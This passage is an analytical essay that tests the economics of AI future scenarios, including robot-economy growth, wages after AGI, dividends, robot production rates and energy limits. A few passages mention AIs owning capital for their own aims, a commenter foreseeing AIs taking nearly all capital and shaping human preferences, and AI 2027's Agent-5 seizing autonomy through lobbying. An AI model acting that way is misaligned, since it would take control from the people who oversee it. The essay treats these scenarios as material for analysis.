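To see how this works, suppose an economy has only two goods, robots and steel. It starts the year with 100 robots and 1,000 tonnes of steel, and every robot wears out after a year. Half the robots work in steel mills, where each makes 40 tonnes, for a total of 2,000. The other half use up the original 1,000 tonnes to build 200 new robots, at 5 tonnes each. The economy ends the year with 200 robots and 2,000 tonnes of steel, double what it started with, and can repeat the process at twice the scale.

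All the output has a buyer, even though no person has bought anything. If a robot costs as much as 20 tonnes of steel, the robot makers can exchange 100 of their new robots for the mills' entire 2,000 tonnes. Each industry then has exactly what it needs for the next year and has doubled its money. In the identity, consumption is zero and investment is all of GDP. If people took a fifth of the robots and steel each year for their own use, the economy would still grow by 60% a year, instead of 100%.

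So growth does not logically require consumers, but today's economy might not turn into von Neumann's if its consumers lost their incomes. Steel mills have no use for a restaurant chain's dinners, and factories that make washing machines may take years to convert. The example also leaves out land, ore and energy, any of which could run short. And it doesn't explain why owners would keep accumulating machines that never make anything for them. They might want to outdo a rival, arm a country or consume more later, or the machines might belong to AIs with aims of their own. A scenario with this kind of economy needs to include a motive like these.

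*Growth Without Us* (Sahil Sharma, August 2026) applies von Neumann's model to firms that own machines, and finds that the human share of the economy shrinks. This could happen quickly. For example, if the machine economy starts at 2% of output and grows by 50% a year, while everything that serves people grows by 2% a year, the machine economy makes up about half of output after ten years and 98% after twenty. By then people would be consuming almost 50% more than at the start, so a vanishing share need not mean poverty. It might mean a loss of influence, however, and people's ability to obtain the goods would still depend on wages, ownership and transfers.

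*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a similar division, except that the AIs themselves own capital. As long as the AIs respect human property, people can keep their own economy alongside the AIs' much faster-growing one. The human share of the total economy gradually approaches zero, and the AIs receive all the benefits of the faster growth. Both papers suggest that a scenario can resemble Ghost GDP without the crash, with rising output, stagnant human incomes and no shortage of buyers.

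### Where do the savings go?

Imas and von Neumann reach opposite results largely because Imas assumes that owners run out of profitable things to build, while von Neumann assumes they never do. So when a scenario moves most income to people who save most of it, its author has to explain what investment would absorb their savings.

Readers can often check this against the scenario's growth rate. In Imas's model, investing 15% of output is just enough to maintain the capital stock. Investing a little over half, as the model requires after AGI, would make the capital stock grow by about 13% a year. If AGI creates enough worthwhile projects to absorb that much investment, the owners can invest their savings and output need not fall. That share is high but not absurd, since China has invested more than 40% of its output for about two decades.

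Plan A is well past this point. Its economy grows by about 85% a year in the early 2030s, and at Imas's ratio of capital to output, growing that fast would require investing more than two and a half times the economy's total output. The plan's machines must therefore earn back their cost much faster than today's do. Even then, its economy seems more likely to run short of savings than of ways to invest them.

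Citrini's memo depends on the opposite, a world in which AI replaces workers without creating much to invest in. Flight's last two conditions for a slump conflict here, because expanding computing power without limit normally means building many data centres and power stations. The memo offers a way around this by having cheaper AI models run on people's own phones and laptops. If replacing an office worker took only a little computing power, most of the saved salary would become profit, and companies would not need to spend it on new equipment. But the memo also has turbines sold out until 2040, which suggests that companies are still building a lot.

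## Who owns the machines, and does the income add up?

Every dollar spent on output becomes someone's income. Workers receive wages, and the owners of machines, buildings, companies and land receive profits, interest and rent, which together are capital income. Governments tax both and pay some back to households as transfers, such as pensions or the dividend in Plan A. A reader can trace a scenario's income by dividing output into wages and capital income, then asking who owns the capital, how much of its income the government takes and who receives that money. In Citrini's memo, for example, the owners' share must rise from 44% to 54% while the economy slumps.

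### What would a person's work be worth?

Restrepo (2025) shows in *We Won't be Missed* that once computers can do all valuable work, pay approaches the cost of the computing power that could replace the worker. If a machine translator as good as a person costs $8 an hour to run, no employer will pay a person more than $8 an hour. Someone who accepts $8 can still find work, because hiring her frees the machine for something else.

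In the simplest version of Restrepo's model, output approaches

Y = A × (Q + H)

Labour's share of income is H / (Q + H), where Q is the economy's computing power and H is the computing power it would take to replace every worker. The share tends to zero because Q keeps growing and H doesn't. People might keep some work, such as hospitality or crafts, because the economy can grow without more of it. But that work would pay less than the cost of the machines that could do it, since companies would otherwise automate it.

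The formula also gives a rough check on a scenario's dates. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, quotes the plan's cap on American computing power in 2032 as the equivalent of 5 billion H100s, AI chips that each perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. The United States has about 170 million workers, and Restrepo's estimates of the computing power equivalent to one person run from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations per second. American workers could then earn at most about 3% of national income in 2032 under the lowest estimate, and at most 97% under the highest. Any labour share given for that year therefore depends on a guess, stated or not, about how much computing power it takes to replace a person.

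Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high as in a world without AI. If they were lower, some workers could set up a zone without AGI and produce more there than they were adding to the AGI economy. This seems to contradict *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024), which finds that wages collapse when machines can do everything.

Korinek and Suh rank the tasks in the economy by how hard they are to automate. Machines can do every task below a certain level of difficulty, and people can do them all. Suppose that for every worker there are enough machines to do the work of three people, and that tasks are poor substitutes for one another (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5). Their basic model then gives these results, with the wage before automation set to 1:

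| Tasks that machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 25% | 1.7 | 1.7 | 96% |
| 50% | 3.0 | 2.3 | 75% |
| 60% | 3.6 | 2.0 | 57% |
| 75% or more | 4.0 | 1.0 | 25% |

At first, automation raises wages, because machines do the easy tasks and the economy needs people for the rest. Once more than 50% of tasks are automated, wages fall as workers crowd into too few tasks. At 75%, there are no longer enough human-only tasks for everyone, so people compete with machines and earn what a machine earns. Wages are then at their lowest, even though a quarter of all tasks still require a person. If there were enough machines to do the work of nine people for each worker, wages would reach that point at 90%, which is why Korinek and Suh describe wages as depending on a race between automation and the building of machines. They also consider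 the possibility that there is no limit to how difficult human work can be, in which case wages might rise forever.

The table suggests how both papers can be right. The wage ends where it began, as Restrepo's proof requires, but workers who earned the peak wage have lost more than half their pay. Restrepo compares the AGI world with one that has no computing power at all, so his result is compatible with a large fall from today's wages. He also finds that total wages can drop suddenly during the transition if new algorithms arrive when computing power is already plentiful.

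### Trade without a living wage

People who expect human work to survive AGI often appeal to comparative advantage, the economist David Ricardo's principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AI can produce 100 reports or 20 designs in an hour, and a person can produce one report or a tenth of a design. The AI gives up a fifth of a design for each report it writes, while the person gives up only a tenth, so both can gain if the person writes reports and buys designs from the AI.

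But if the AI costs $1 an hour to run, then a report sells for one cent and the person earns one cent an hour. That is twice what she could earn by making designs, but too little to buy food. Comparative advantage guarantees that some trade is worthwhile; it doesn't guarantee a wage she can live on. An employer might not even hire her at that wage, since checking her work would cost more than a cent.

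Ricardo's principle does not guarantee that people will keep a line of work to themselves either. Restrepo points out that if AIs did one set of tasks and people did another, output from the AIs' tasks would grow with the supply of computing power while output from the people's tasks stayed fixed. If the economy needed both, it would be profitable to move some computing power into the people's tasks.

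Workers could refuse the cent and trade among themselves, as in Restrepo's zone without AGI, but they would have to bid against the AGI economy for land and energy. Restrepo accepts that his guarantee for wages fails when such resources are scarce, though combined income from wages and land would still rise. Farm owners could then be rich while tenants could no longer afford their rent. A scenario that relies on people opting out therefore works only if they own the land they need.

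### How big a transfer?

Suppose output is 100 and households that live on wages receive 60. AGI then cuts the labour share to 5%, and the government taxes capital income to bring those households back to 60. How heavy the tax must be depends mostly on how much the economy has grown:

| Output | Wages | Capital income | Transfer needed | Share of capital income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 95 | 55 | 58% |
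| 200 | 10 | 190 | 50 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 950 | 10 | 1% |

If output grows twelvefold, wages alone come to 60 and no transfer is necessary. So a society with explosive growth can afford to support everyone, but one with a slump or ordinary growth may struggle to do so.

Restoring these households' share of output is much harder. Giving them 60% of the total requires 58% of capital income, however large the economy becomes. Their share matters for things whose supply doesn't grow with the economy. If output is 1,000 and these households receive 60, they can buy as many machine-made goods as before, and probably more, but the owners can now outbid them for any house near the sea.

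Land as a whole may stay cheap for some time. The price of a median American house buys more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, as the economist Philip Trammell points out in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), an essay written with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, though Trammell expects that share to approach 100% if solar panels and robot factories eventually fill the planet.

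### Owners, heirs and savers

If nearly all income comes from capital and there are no transfers, income is about as unequal as ownership of capital. According to Trammell, the richest 1% of American households own 54% of the publicly traded shares held by households, and the poorer half own 1%. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

Trammell argues that accumulating capital tended in the past to correct the inequality it caused. When there were more hammers than workers could use, hammer owners earned lower returns and workers earned higher pay. Robots that can operate without workers would remove this correction. The wealth gap between those who save the most and earn the best returns and everyone else would then grow indefinitely. Trammell concludes that only a steep, worldwide tax on capital could prevent extreme wealth inequality.

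Such a tax would be hard to collect because investors could move their new investment abroad. If one country raised its tax and all new investment went to another, the second country would have twice as much capital as the first in about a decade at a 5% return, and in less than a year at a 100% return. The tax would also slow growth, which in such an economy comes from reinvesting capital income. A government could avoid part of the problem by owning shares instead of taxing them. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) notes that a national investment fund receives its dividends wherever a company moves, as do citizens who own shares directly.

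Who saves also matters for growth. In "Robots Are Us", the model by Benzell and colleagues, automation erodes the savings that pay for machines, and the economy shrinks. Trammell agrees that young people's wages will no longer build up capital after full automation, but expects wealthy families, trusts and foundations to go on saving, so that the economy grows while heirs inherit nearly all of it. Transfers to the young could prevent both outcomes, but only if the young saved some of the money or a public fund invested it for them.

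### Testing the Citizen's Dividend

In Plan A, the government sells permits for robots and computing power and pays most of the revenue to American adults as a dividend. Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* puts the dividend at $45,000 a person in 2032, $1 million by 2035 and $10 million by 2040. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives a higher figure for 2035, $1.6 million, perhaps because the two accounts adjust differently for falling prices.

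The 2032 payment is affordable on the plan's own numbers. Paying about 270 million adults $45,000 each would take $12 trillion. Robots are capped at 80 million that year, and a permit costs about $200,000. If companies need a new permit for every robot each year, the permits raise $16 trillion. If they pay only once per robot, and the number of robots has quadrupled since the year before, permits for the 60 million new robots raise $12 trillion. Permits for computing power would add to either figure.

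A dividend of a million dollars each would be much harder to fund in 2035. It would total $270 trillion, more than eight times current US output. For that to be half of output, the economy would have to reach $540 trillion. Even if it grew 85% a year from 2032, it would have to be about $85 trillion in 2032, over two and a half times its present size. Getting there would require average growth of nearly 18% a year from 2026. With slower growth before 2032, or with Alexander's $1.6 million, the dividend would take most of output. An economy growing at 85% a year must also invest heavily, so Americans would have to save a good part of their million dollars.

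The difficulty comes from tying the dividend to computing power, which can quadruple in a year under the plan's cap, while output does not quite double. A dividend that grows as fast as computing power must take a growing share of output. The problem is smaller by 2040, because the dividend rises only tenfold in the last five years while output rises about 22-fold. The dollar figures for 2035 may not represent present-day purchasing power, but then readers can learn little from them about how well people live.

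Séb Krier, who works at an AI company, objects to the plan's growth rates and to having permit revenue pay for the whole benefit. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (AI Futures Project, 2026) quotes him on growth. He thinks the plan moves too quickly from AIs that can perform tasks to robots that companies can legally and reliably use in place of almost all workers. The group replies that he does not engage with its detailed case for fast growth. Krier's doubt about growth matters more than his doubt about permits, because a permit fee creates no output and only transfers part of the robots' earnings to the public. The fee can be large if robots are very profitable and the cap keeps them scarce, and the plan assumes both. The treaty also makes the fee easier to collect than Trammell's tax, because owners cannot escape it by building unlimited robots in another signatory country.

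The plan also pays adults outside the United States and China, about 4 billion people, an average of $1,200 a year, rising to $10,000 by 2035. These payments would cost $4.8 trillion a year at first, or about 4% of what the world produces today. By 2035 they would cost $40 trillion a year, compared with $270 trillion for payments to Americans. Sharing that $310 trillion equally would give each recipient about $73,000 a year. A reader commenting on *Job less utopia macroeconomics in the age of AGI* reports that the foreign payment is smaller only for the sake of plausibility.

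Plan A's world therefore produces enough to fund a global basic income, but poor countries may not be able to obtain it. Trammell expects them to stop catching up with rich ones, because their cheap labour will no longer attract investment and their natural resources will bring in little. In *The Missing Institution*, Anna Yelizarova of the Windfall Trust argues for a global dividend system. A scenario that includes such payments needs an institution of this kind and a reason for the countries with the machines to fund it.

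### Would people still own anything?

All these calculations assume that the owners are people and that somebody enforces their claims. Critics of economic models of AGI object that these assumptions settle the most important questions before the modelling starts. If AIs can own capital, the 95% of income that goes to owners in the transfer example may go to machines, and a 1% tax raises money only if the government can collect it from them. If AIs also buy things for their own purposes, consumption can rise sharply while people get nothing. Even shares owned by people have value only while courts and police enforce the owners' claims.

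A commenter on Trammell's essay made much the same points. The commenter expects AIs to end up with nearly all capital, because fast technological change creates new kinds of assets, which AIs will understand better than human investors do. The commenter also questions whether people would keep control of the state, and whether their preferences would remain their own when more capable minds could shape them.

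Economists can reply that a narrow model is useful because it holds such things fixed. Restrepo states his two premises, that computers can do all work and that computing power grows without limit, and says where his guarantee for wages fails. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), in a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, cover only the years to 2030 and give three scenarios. In the most extreme, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work and the economy grows by 15% a year. Ye and Benzell (2024), in *Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI*, argue that analyzing scenarios is wise even when nobody knows how likely each one is. A model of this kind can show that wages fall even if property rights hold, and anyone who doubts that they will hold can then consider that as a further problem.

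This defence works as long as the conclusions stay as narrow as the assumptions. Trammell says he is only exploring what Piketty's account of inequality would imply in an automated world. But he also advises readers who want their heirs to own a meaningful share of the future to accumulate capital early, take unusual risks and save almost everything if they succeed. That advice is sound only if capital bought today still entitles its human owner to something after AGI, which the model assumes.

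## Could it be built in the time the story allows?

Plan A's robot permits can pay for a dividend in 2032 only if American companies can build 80 million robots by then and want to build more. Whether they can build that many depends on how fast factories can make machines, including the machines needed for new factories.

### Counting doublings

To test a date, divide the quantity a scenario ends with by the quantity it starts with, and work out how many doublings that takes:

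n = log₂(end ÷ start)

The doubling time a scenario implies is the time available divided by the number of doublings needed. Going from a million robots to a billion takes about 10 doublings, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so it would take ten years at one doubling a year. If the story allows five years, the number of robots has to double every six months, which a reader can compare with how fast factories have expanded in the past.

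The starting number of robots matters much less than how quickly it doubles. If one million robots doubled every year, there would be a billion after about ten years. Starting with two million would shorten that by one year, but doubling every two years instead would add ten.

In Plan A, world output grows 200-fold during the 2030s, assuming that is what the AI Futures Project meant in its misprinted footnote. That is one doubling every 16 months. The plan's yearly figures for the United States imply slightly slower growth. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, gives growth of about 50% in 2032, and *Plan A by AI 2040* gives a bit over 80% a year from 2033 to 2039. Together these multiply output about a hundredfold, so reaching 200 would also require U.S. output to double over 2030 and 2031 combined, or other countries to grow faster than the United States. Hamamoto, who reread the plan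 in October 2026, warns that its authors keep revising it, so anyone who checks these numbers should note the version.

US output normally grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it every 23 years. In *Superintelligence soon*, Pethokoukis (2026) finds the plan's economics weak even if one accepts its technology. Hamamoto reports that Pethokoukis thinks 50% growth over five years would already be extraordinary for a rich economy; in the plan, it takes one year. The reviewer on LessWrong is less sceptical and guesses that output would grow by 30–60% a year, doubling every 18 to 32 months.

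Past growth is strong evidence against very rapid growth after AGI if the future economy works like past ones. But it may work differently, because it could manufacture its own workers, which no past economy could do.

### How fast can machines make machines?

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, estimates how fast an economy would grow if AI could do all the cognitive work people do and could therefore also operate robots. He assumes no other new technology. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of people earning $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. This payback period is not the economy's doubling time, because the money for a second robot may be available before there is a factory to build it.

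Binder finds the doubling time with input-output analysis, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. Input-output tables record what each industry buys from every other industry to make its product. In 1945, Leontief used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Binder combines the 2017 US tables, which cover 402 industries, with records of each industry's equipment and buildings. From these he calculates the von Neumann growth rate, which is how fast the economy would grow if all output were reinvested.

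On these figures, physical output doubles about once a year. Today's economy grows far more slowly, mainly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building many more factories would be pointless without more workers to staff them. Robots remove that limit, and robots and chips are cheap enough that output would double almost as fast even if they cost ten times as much.

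A new factory produces nothing while it is under construction. In an economy that doubles every year, a two-year wait is very expensive, because the same resources could have quadrupled elsewhere. A simplified version of Binder's correction treats all equipment and buildings alike. If g₀ is the growth rate without delays and L is the average wait, the actual growth rate g satisfies

g × e^(gL) = g₀

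Binder's technical post, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, gives a g₀ of 0.788 a year for factories running at an emergency pace. The average wait is about half the construction time, since builders commit materials gradually. The formula then gives these doubling times:

| Construction time | Average wait | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 11 months |
| 6 months | 3 months | 12 months |
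| 2 years | 1 year | 17 months |
| 4 years | 2 years | 22 months |
| 10 years | 5 years | 35 months |

In Binder's full calculation, output also doubles in well under two years with realistic delays. Even if every project took ten years, output would double about every three years, far faster than today.

People will also want to consume some of the output. If they consume half and reinvest the rest, Binder finds that output doubles every 20 months, or grows about 52% a year. That is close to Plan A's figure for 2032. Growth of 85% a year would require reinvesting at least three-quarters of output, unless AIs had found better ways to produce things. A dividend that takes half of output in 2035 is therefore harder to believe. The comparison is rough, because Plan A assumes rapid technical progress and Binder measures physical output instead of GDP.

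Binder's yearly doubling also applies to an economy that already has the right factories. Ours makes too many consumer goods and services and too few machine tools. In his model of the transition, investors outbid one another for machinery and construction workers, prices of physical goods rise at first, and factories may even hire more people. Total production takes several years to double, while electricity takes about four years to double and another two to double again.

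The transition is a problem for Plan A's early dates. According to Hamamoto, AIs and robots do only about 20% of the work by economic value in 2032, and about 85% in 2035. People therefore still do most of the work in 2032, when the economy grows by 50%. These figures could be consistent if machine labour has become so cheap that its value understates how much of it there is. Otherwise, the growth must come from something other than replacing workers.

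### What a robot factory needs

Unlike Binder, who starts from the whole economy, Denain and Rivière (2026) of Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, start from robots. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, they ask what would happen if robots suddenly became good enough to do most manual work at the end of 2027. They assume that ordinary managers and workers run the expansion of robot production.

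| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Plausible yearly output by end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 5–10 million |
| Quadrupeds | 81,000 | 10 months | 8–15 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 300–500 million |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years | – |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years | – |

The doubling time for humanoid robots is calculated from a tiny base, and most buyers want them for research or marketing. Yet reaching ten million robots a year by the end of 2030 would require the annual number to keep doubling every six or seven months for five years.

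Wars provide some evidence of how much urgency can speed up production. American fighter plane production grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. In the cases most like robotics, Denain and Rivière find that a sudden rise in demand multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. But the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

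The first limit is how quickly factories can be built. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, but a comparable Western project usually takes at least two years. Converting an existing American car plant takes six to ten months. Making ten million humanoid robots a year would require about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, with roughly 40,000 people to build them and up to 120,000 to run them. Those numbers are small for a national economy, so a general shortage of workers seems unlikely to stop the expansion.

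Parts are a tighter limit, especially reducers, the precision gears that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. The world makes about three million planetary reducers a year, and a typical humanoid needs six, so current production is enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no reducers go to other uses. Denain and Rivière think suppliers could expand reducer production 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand surged.

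These figures make Plan A's 80 million American robots look early but not absurd. If the world makes humanoids at a rate of ten million a year by the end of 2030 and then quadruples that rate annually, the fastest the plan allows, it will have built about 115 million by the end of 2032. Hamamoto reports that the treaty gives the United States 35% of the world's robots, which would be about 40 million, half the number in the plan. At the plan's own pace, closing that gap would take six more months, and robots that help build robots could make up the difference. The comparison also depends on what counts as a robot. The world already makes 80 million wheeled robots in about two and a half years, though most of them are vacuum cleaners.

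*AI 2027* leaves less time for construction, since only about six months pass in its race ending between superintelligence and Agent-5's almost complete autonomy. On current trends, the world would be making about 200,000 humanoids a year at the end of 2027, when that period begins. Reaching ten million a year six months later would take 5.6 doublings, about one a month. Even the quickest conversion of a car plant would barely be finished by then. Building a robot workforce on that scale would require a superintelligence that can shorten months of construction to weeks, which Denain and Rivière do not try to model. However, Agent-5 gains its power through lobbying and office politics, so the story doesn't need many robots at that stage, though it would need them before the AIs could do without people.

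### Could the doublings get faster?

Assuming a constant doubling time may be too cautious, because manufacturers usually get better at making a product as they make more of it. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Davidson and Hadshar, divides the expansion into three stages. First, AIs direct human workers, using cameras and sensors to follow each person's work. Better workers, better-run companies and office staff moving into manual jobs might together raise physical output about tenfold, which is more than three doublings. Next, robots replace the workers and build more robots. Finally, tiny machines build things at the scale of atoms, where copying can be much faster.

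For the second stage, Forethought starts with the capital that US manufacturers use, which is worth about twice the value they produce each year. At that ratio, manufacturing would need two years to reproduce its equipment. Forethought expects AI management to shorten this to a year or less, although an appendix gives a more cautious estimate of "a few years". Forethought credits Binder with helping to suggest the method, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

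Later doublings depend on learning. Studies of other industries suggest that production must double between one and five times before robots become half as expensive, and Forethought assumes that the growth rate then doubles. Suppose this happens after every three doublings, beginning at one doubling a year. The first three take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the next three take nine months. Going from a million robots to a billion then takes under five and a half years instead of ten. If nothing interrupted the pattern, the number of robots would become infinite after six years:

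3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6

So something must interrupt it, and the result depends heavily on when. Forethought uses biology to estimate the maximum speed. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so it suggests that robot populations might eventually double in days or weeks. But flies can't make industrial equipment such as turbines, so their doubling time may not carry over to robots. Construction time also may not fall in step with cost. A solar panel can become much cheaper while the factory that makes it takes just as long to build.

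### From prototype to everywhere

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate when AIs and robots could keep themselves running and growing without people. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

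Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion cheap, repairable robots. The doubling test suggests this is not much slower than Denain and Rivière's forecast. Going from a thousand robots to 100 million takes 16.6 doublings, so Lee's estimate implies one every 7 to 14 months. He and Cotra disagree mainly about when to start counting. Cotra believes the hardware of today's robots is adequate, so better AI could make them useful. Lee doesn't think the prototype exists yet, because current robots lack the human hand's sense of touch and break down too often to be worth buying.

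His experience reporting on robots supports some caution. He once saw delivery robots that seemed to work well on a university campus and expected them to spread everywhere. Six years later, the company was much larger, but the robots were still uncommon. Waymo's driverless cars could handle 99% of situations about a decade ago, but predicting how long the remaining cases would take proved very hard.

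Lee expects a similar problem with the last 1% of physical work. Somebody has to climb a telephone pole, or be at a particular mine in Chile when a machine jams. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* calls such tasks "weak links" and argues that they would slow growth. As an example, it says people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are nowhere near 100 million times more productive.

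Binder replies that the workers whom machines replace can do whatever machines cannot. If people had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. By then, after more than four doublings, engineers would probably have automated the remaining tasks. This argument is strong if people can easily switch jobs. But if the last tasks require electricians and mine mechanics, and only a tenth of other workers can learn those jobs in time, production could grow less than threefold before workers ran short. A scenario should therefore mention who does the remaining work and how long they take to train.

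Some knowledge is hard to teach because nobody has written it down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, it might take decades to restart the chip factories, even with the machines and textbooks intact. Cotra expects companies to train AIs on this work because it is so valuable, and expects capable AIs to learn the rest by trial and error. A reader of Binder's technical post suggested advanced chips as the main bottleneck. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an economy needs, and that builders can compensate for slow construction by expanding the industry. He conceded that he might have missed a bottleneck inside a larger sector.

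Binder is less worried about mining, which is only about 1% of output. Even if extracting copper and nickel required two to three times as much equipment, growth would slow only slightly. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold. An economy that gave up coal and gas as well as oil would double about every two years at today's costs.

Permits and slow adoption depend on what people choose to do. Binder expects companies to move to places that allow robots, and considers a few years' delay unimportant when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. This is reasonable for his claim that an industrial explosion would happen eventually, but not for a scenario with dates. In *AI 2027*, a two-year wait for a power line would last longer than the whole period between AGI and superintelligence. In Plan A, a similar delay would move much of the growth beyond 2035. Windfall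 Trust's *Brief #14* notes that critics already dispute how quickly AI spreads through the economy in the plan.

### How many doublings does Earth have room for?

Energy use cannot keep doubling on one planet. Hein and Rudelle (2020), in *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth*, put the sunlight reaching Earth at 174,000 terawatts, of which about 30% is reflected back into space. Earth absorbs the remaining 120,000 or so. People use about 20 terawatts, so

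log₂(120,000 ÷ 20) ≈ 12.6

If energy use doubled every year, it would take less than 13 years to equal all the sunlight that Earth absorbs.

Other limits would apply sooner. After allowing for other uses of land, Hein and Rudelle put the practical maximum for renewable energy at between 23 and 114 terawatts, at most two and a half doublings from today. Nuclear fission or fusion could supply more, but nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Hein and Rudelle assume that economic growth would stop if the planet warmed by 7°C. If greenhouse gases cause between 2°C and 5°C of that warming, waste heat would cause the rest after seven to nine doublings of energy use.

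Plan A's 200-fold growth comes close to these limits. World output has grown faster than energy use since 1960. On the trend Hein and Rudelle fit to the data, 200 times the output would need almost 40 times the energy, or about 750 terawatts, which is more than six times their highest figure for renewables. This estimate may be too low, because part of the past trend probably reflects a shift toward services, while a robot economy would shift toward heavy industry. If energy use grew as fast as output, it would reach 4,000 terawatts. Supplying that with nuclear power would warm the planet by more than 2°C through waste heat alone. So Plan A's world in 2040 needs a great deal of nuclear power, or solar panels across much more of the land or sea than people would accept today. In a story with several more doublings after that, industry has to move into space, where most of Banks's Culture already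 lives.

### How hard is the technology?

Counting doublings can help estimate how long it would take to make more of something people already know how to make, but it can't tell us when someone could build the first Dyson sphere, a structure or swarm of collectors that captures most of a star's light. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that people have thought hard about how capable future AIs might be but have seldom asked how difficult particular inventions are. It proposes defining one technology precisely, stating how many AIs there are and what they can do, and then estimating how long they would need to develop it. An estimate for AIs no better than human experts would still be useful, because smarter ones should be at least as fast.

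Answering this question builds on exploratory engineering, which uses known physics to design things that nobody can build yet. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could propel a rocket into space and that gunpowder could not. A rocket first reached space 41 years later. Arthur C. Clarke described how three satellites above the equator could relay radio and television around the world, about 19 years before it happened. Epoch AI acknowledges that it picked these examples because they succeeded, and that a full list of attempts might look much worse.

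Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg applied the approach to settling space. They combined a 1980s design for a self-copying probe with a procedure for taking planets apart, and worked through the physics. They concluded that within decades humanity could launch a project to colonise every galaxy it can reach. If their design is sound, a scenario with interstellar probes is physically possible. Its writer still has to explain who develops the probe by the date in the story, and how.

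According to Epoch AI, Binder has come closest to including the AIs in such an estimate. He designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour and found that it could double in a matter of weeks. He had estimated a doubling time of about a year for a whole economy that copies American industry as it was in 2017, so a purpose-built system might grow perhaps ten times faster. An author who wants to use the faster figure should describe the purpose-built system.

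Faster thinking shortens only part of the work. Suppose a technology would take human researchers 20 years, with 15 years of thinking and five years of waiting for experiments. AIs that think a hundred times faster would finish the thinking in about two months, but the project would still take more than five years unless they could run the experiments in parallel or skip some. A story that has the technology ready in one year needs to explain how its AIs avoid most of that waiting.

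## What do growth and compute models add to a story?

An author who speeds up research in a story has to keep several other numbers consistent with the change. AI researchers need chips to run on and more chips for their experiments, somebody has to pay for the chips, and the date of every invention depends on the number of chips. In *AI 2027*, for example, limited computing power holds back even Agent-4's research. In a quantitative model, these links are equations, so an author can't move a date without also changing the chip supply or the speed of research. Readers can then change one input at a time to see which ones the story depends on.

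### From spending to chips and back

Most models of AI progress use a quantity called effective compute, which is the computing power that goes into training an AI multiplied by the efficiency of its software. If better methods let a company train an equally good AI with half as many chips, software efficiency has doubled.

Suppose a story needs an AI with 1,000 times today's effective compute. If training compute and software efficiency both triple every year, effective compute grows ninefold a year and the AI arrives in just over three years. If a chip embargo stops training compute from growing, the AI arrives in just over six years. An author who wants both the embargo and the three-year date has to make software efficiency grow ninefold a year, perhaps by having AIs do much of the research.

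These quantities form a loop. Spending buys chips. More chips and better software raise effective compute, which makes AIs more capable. Those AIs then take over some research, which improves software faster, and some other work, which earns money for more chips.

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE both include automated research. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), both use the human brain to estimate how much computing power it would take to train AGI. They divide software and hardware research into many tasks, and assume a ratio between the effective compute AIs need to do all the tasks and the amount they need to do the first 20%. With its median settings, GATE has AGI arriving in 2034. Davidson's model gave 2040 at first, but chips and software improved faster than expected, and newer data on both moved the date to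 the late 2020s or early 2030s.

More research does not raise software efficiency in proportion, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. A standard way to write this is

g = c × R^λ ÷ A^β

Here A is software efficiency, g is its growth rate, R is research effort, and c, λ and β are positive constants. Doubling research effort once raises the growth rate only temporarily, because growth slows again as A rises. But AIs are software, so better software also increases research effort. If R is proportional to A^k, then g is proportional to A^(λk − β), and progress on a fixed supply of chips keeps accelerating only if λk is greater than β. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) treats the strength of this loop as the key question about an intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve AI faster and faster.

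In the AI Futures Project's current model, AIs first take over coding, then "research taste" (skill at choosing and interpreting experiments), and finally improve themselves without human researchers. In the median case of the December 2025 version, if only research taste improved, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed would take 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of the simulations, the doublings get shorter instead. The model leaves out automated chip production and the wider economy, so it can't test a story in which AI profits pay for ever more chips.

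### Which inputs matter?

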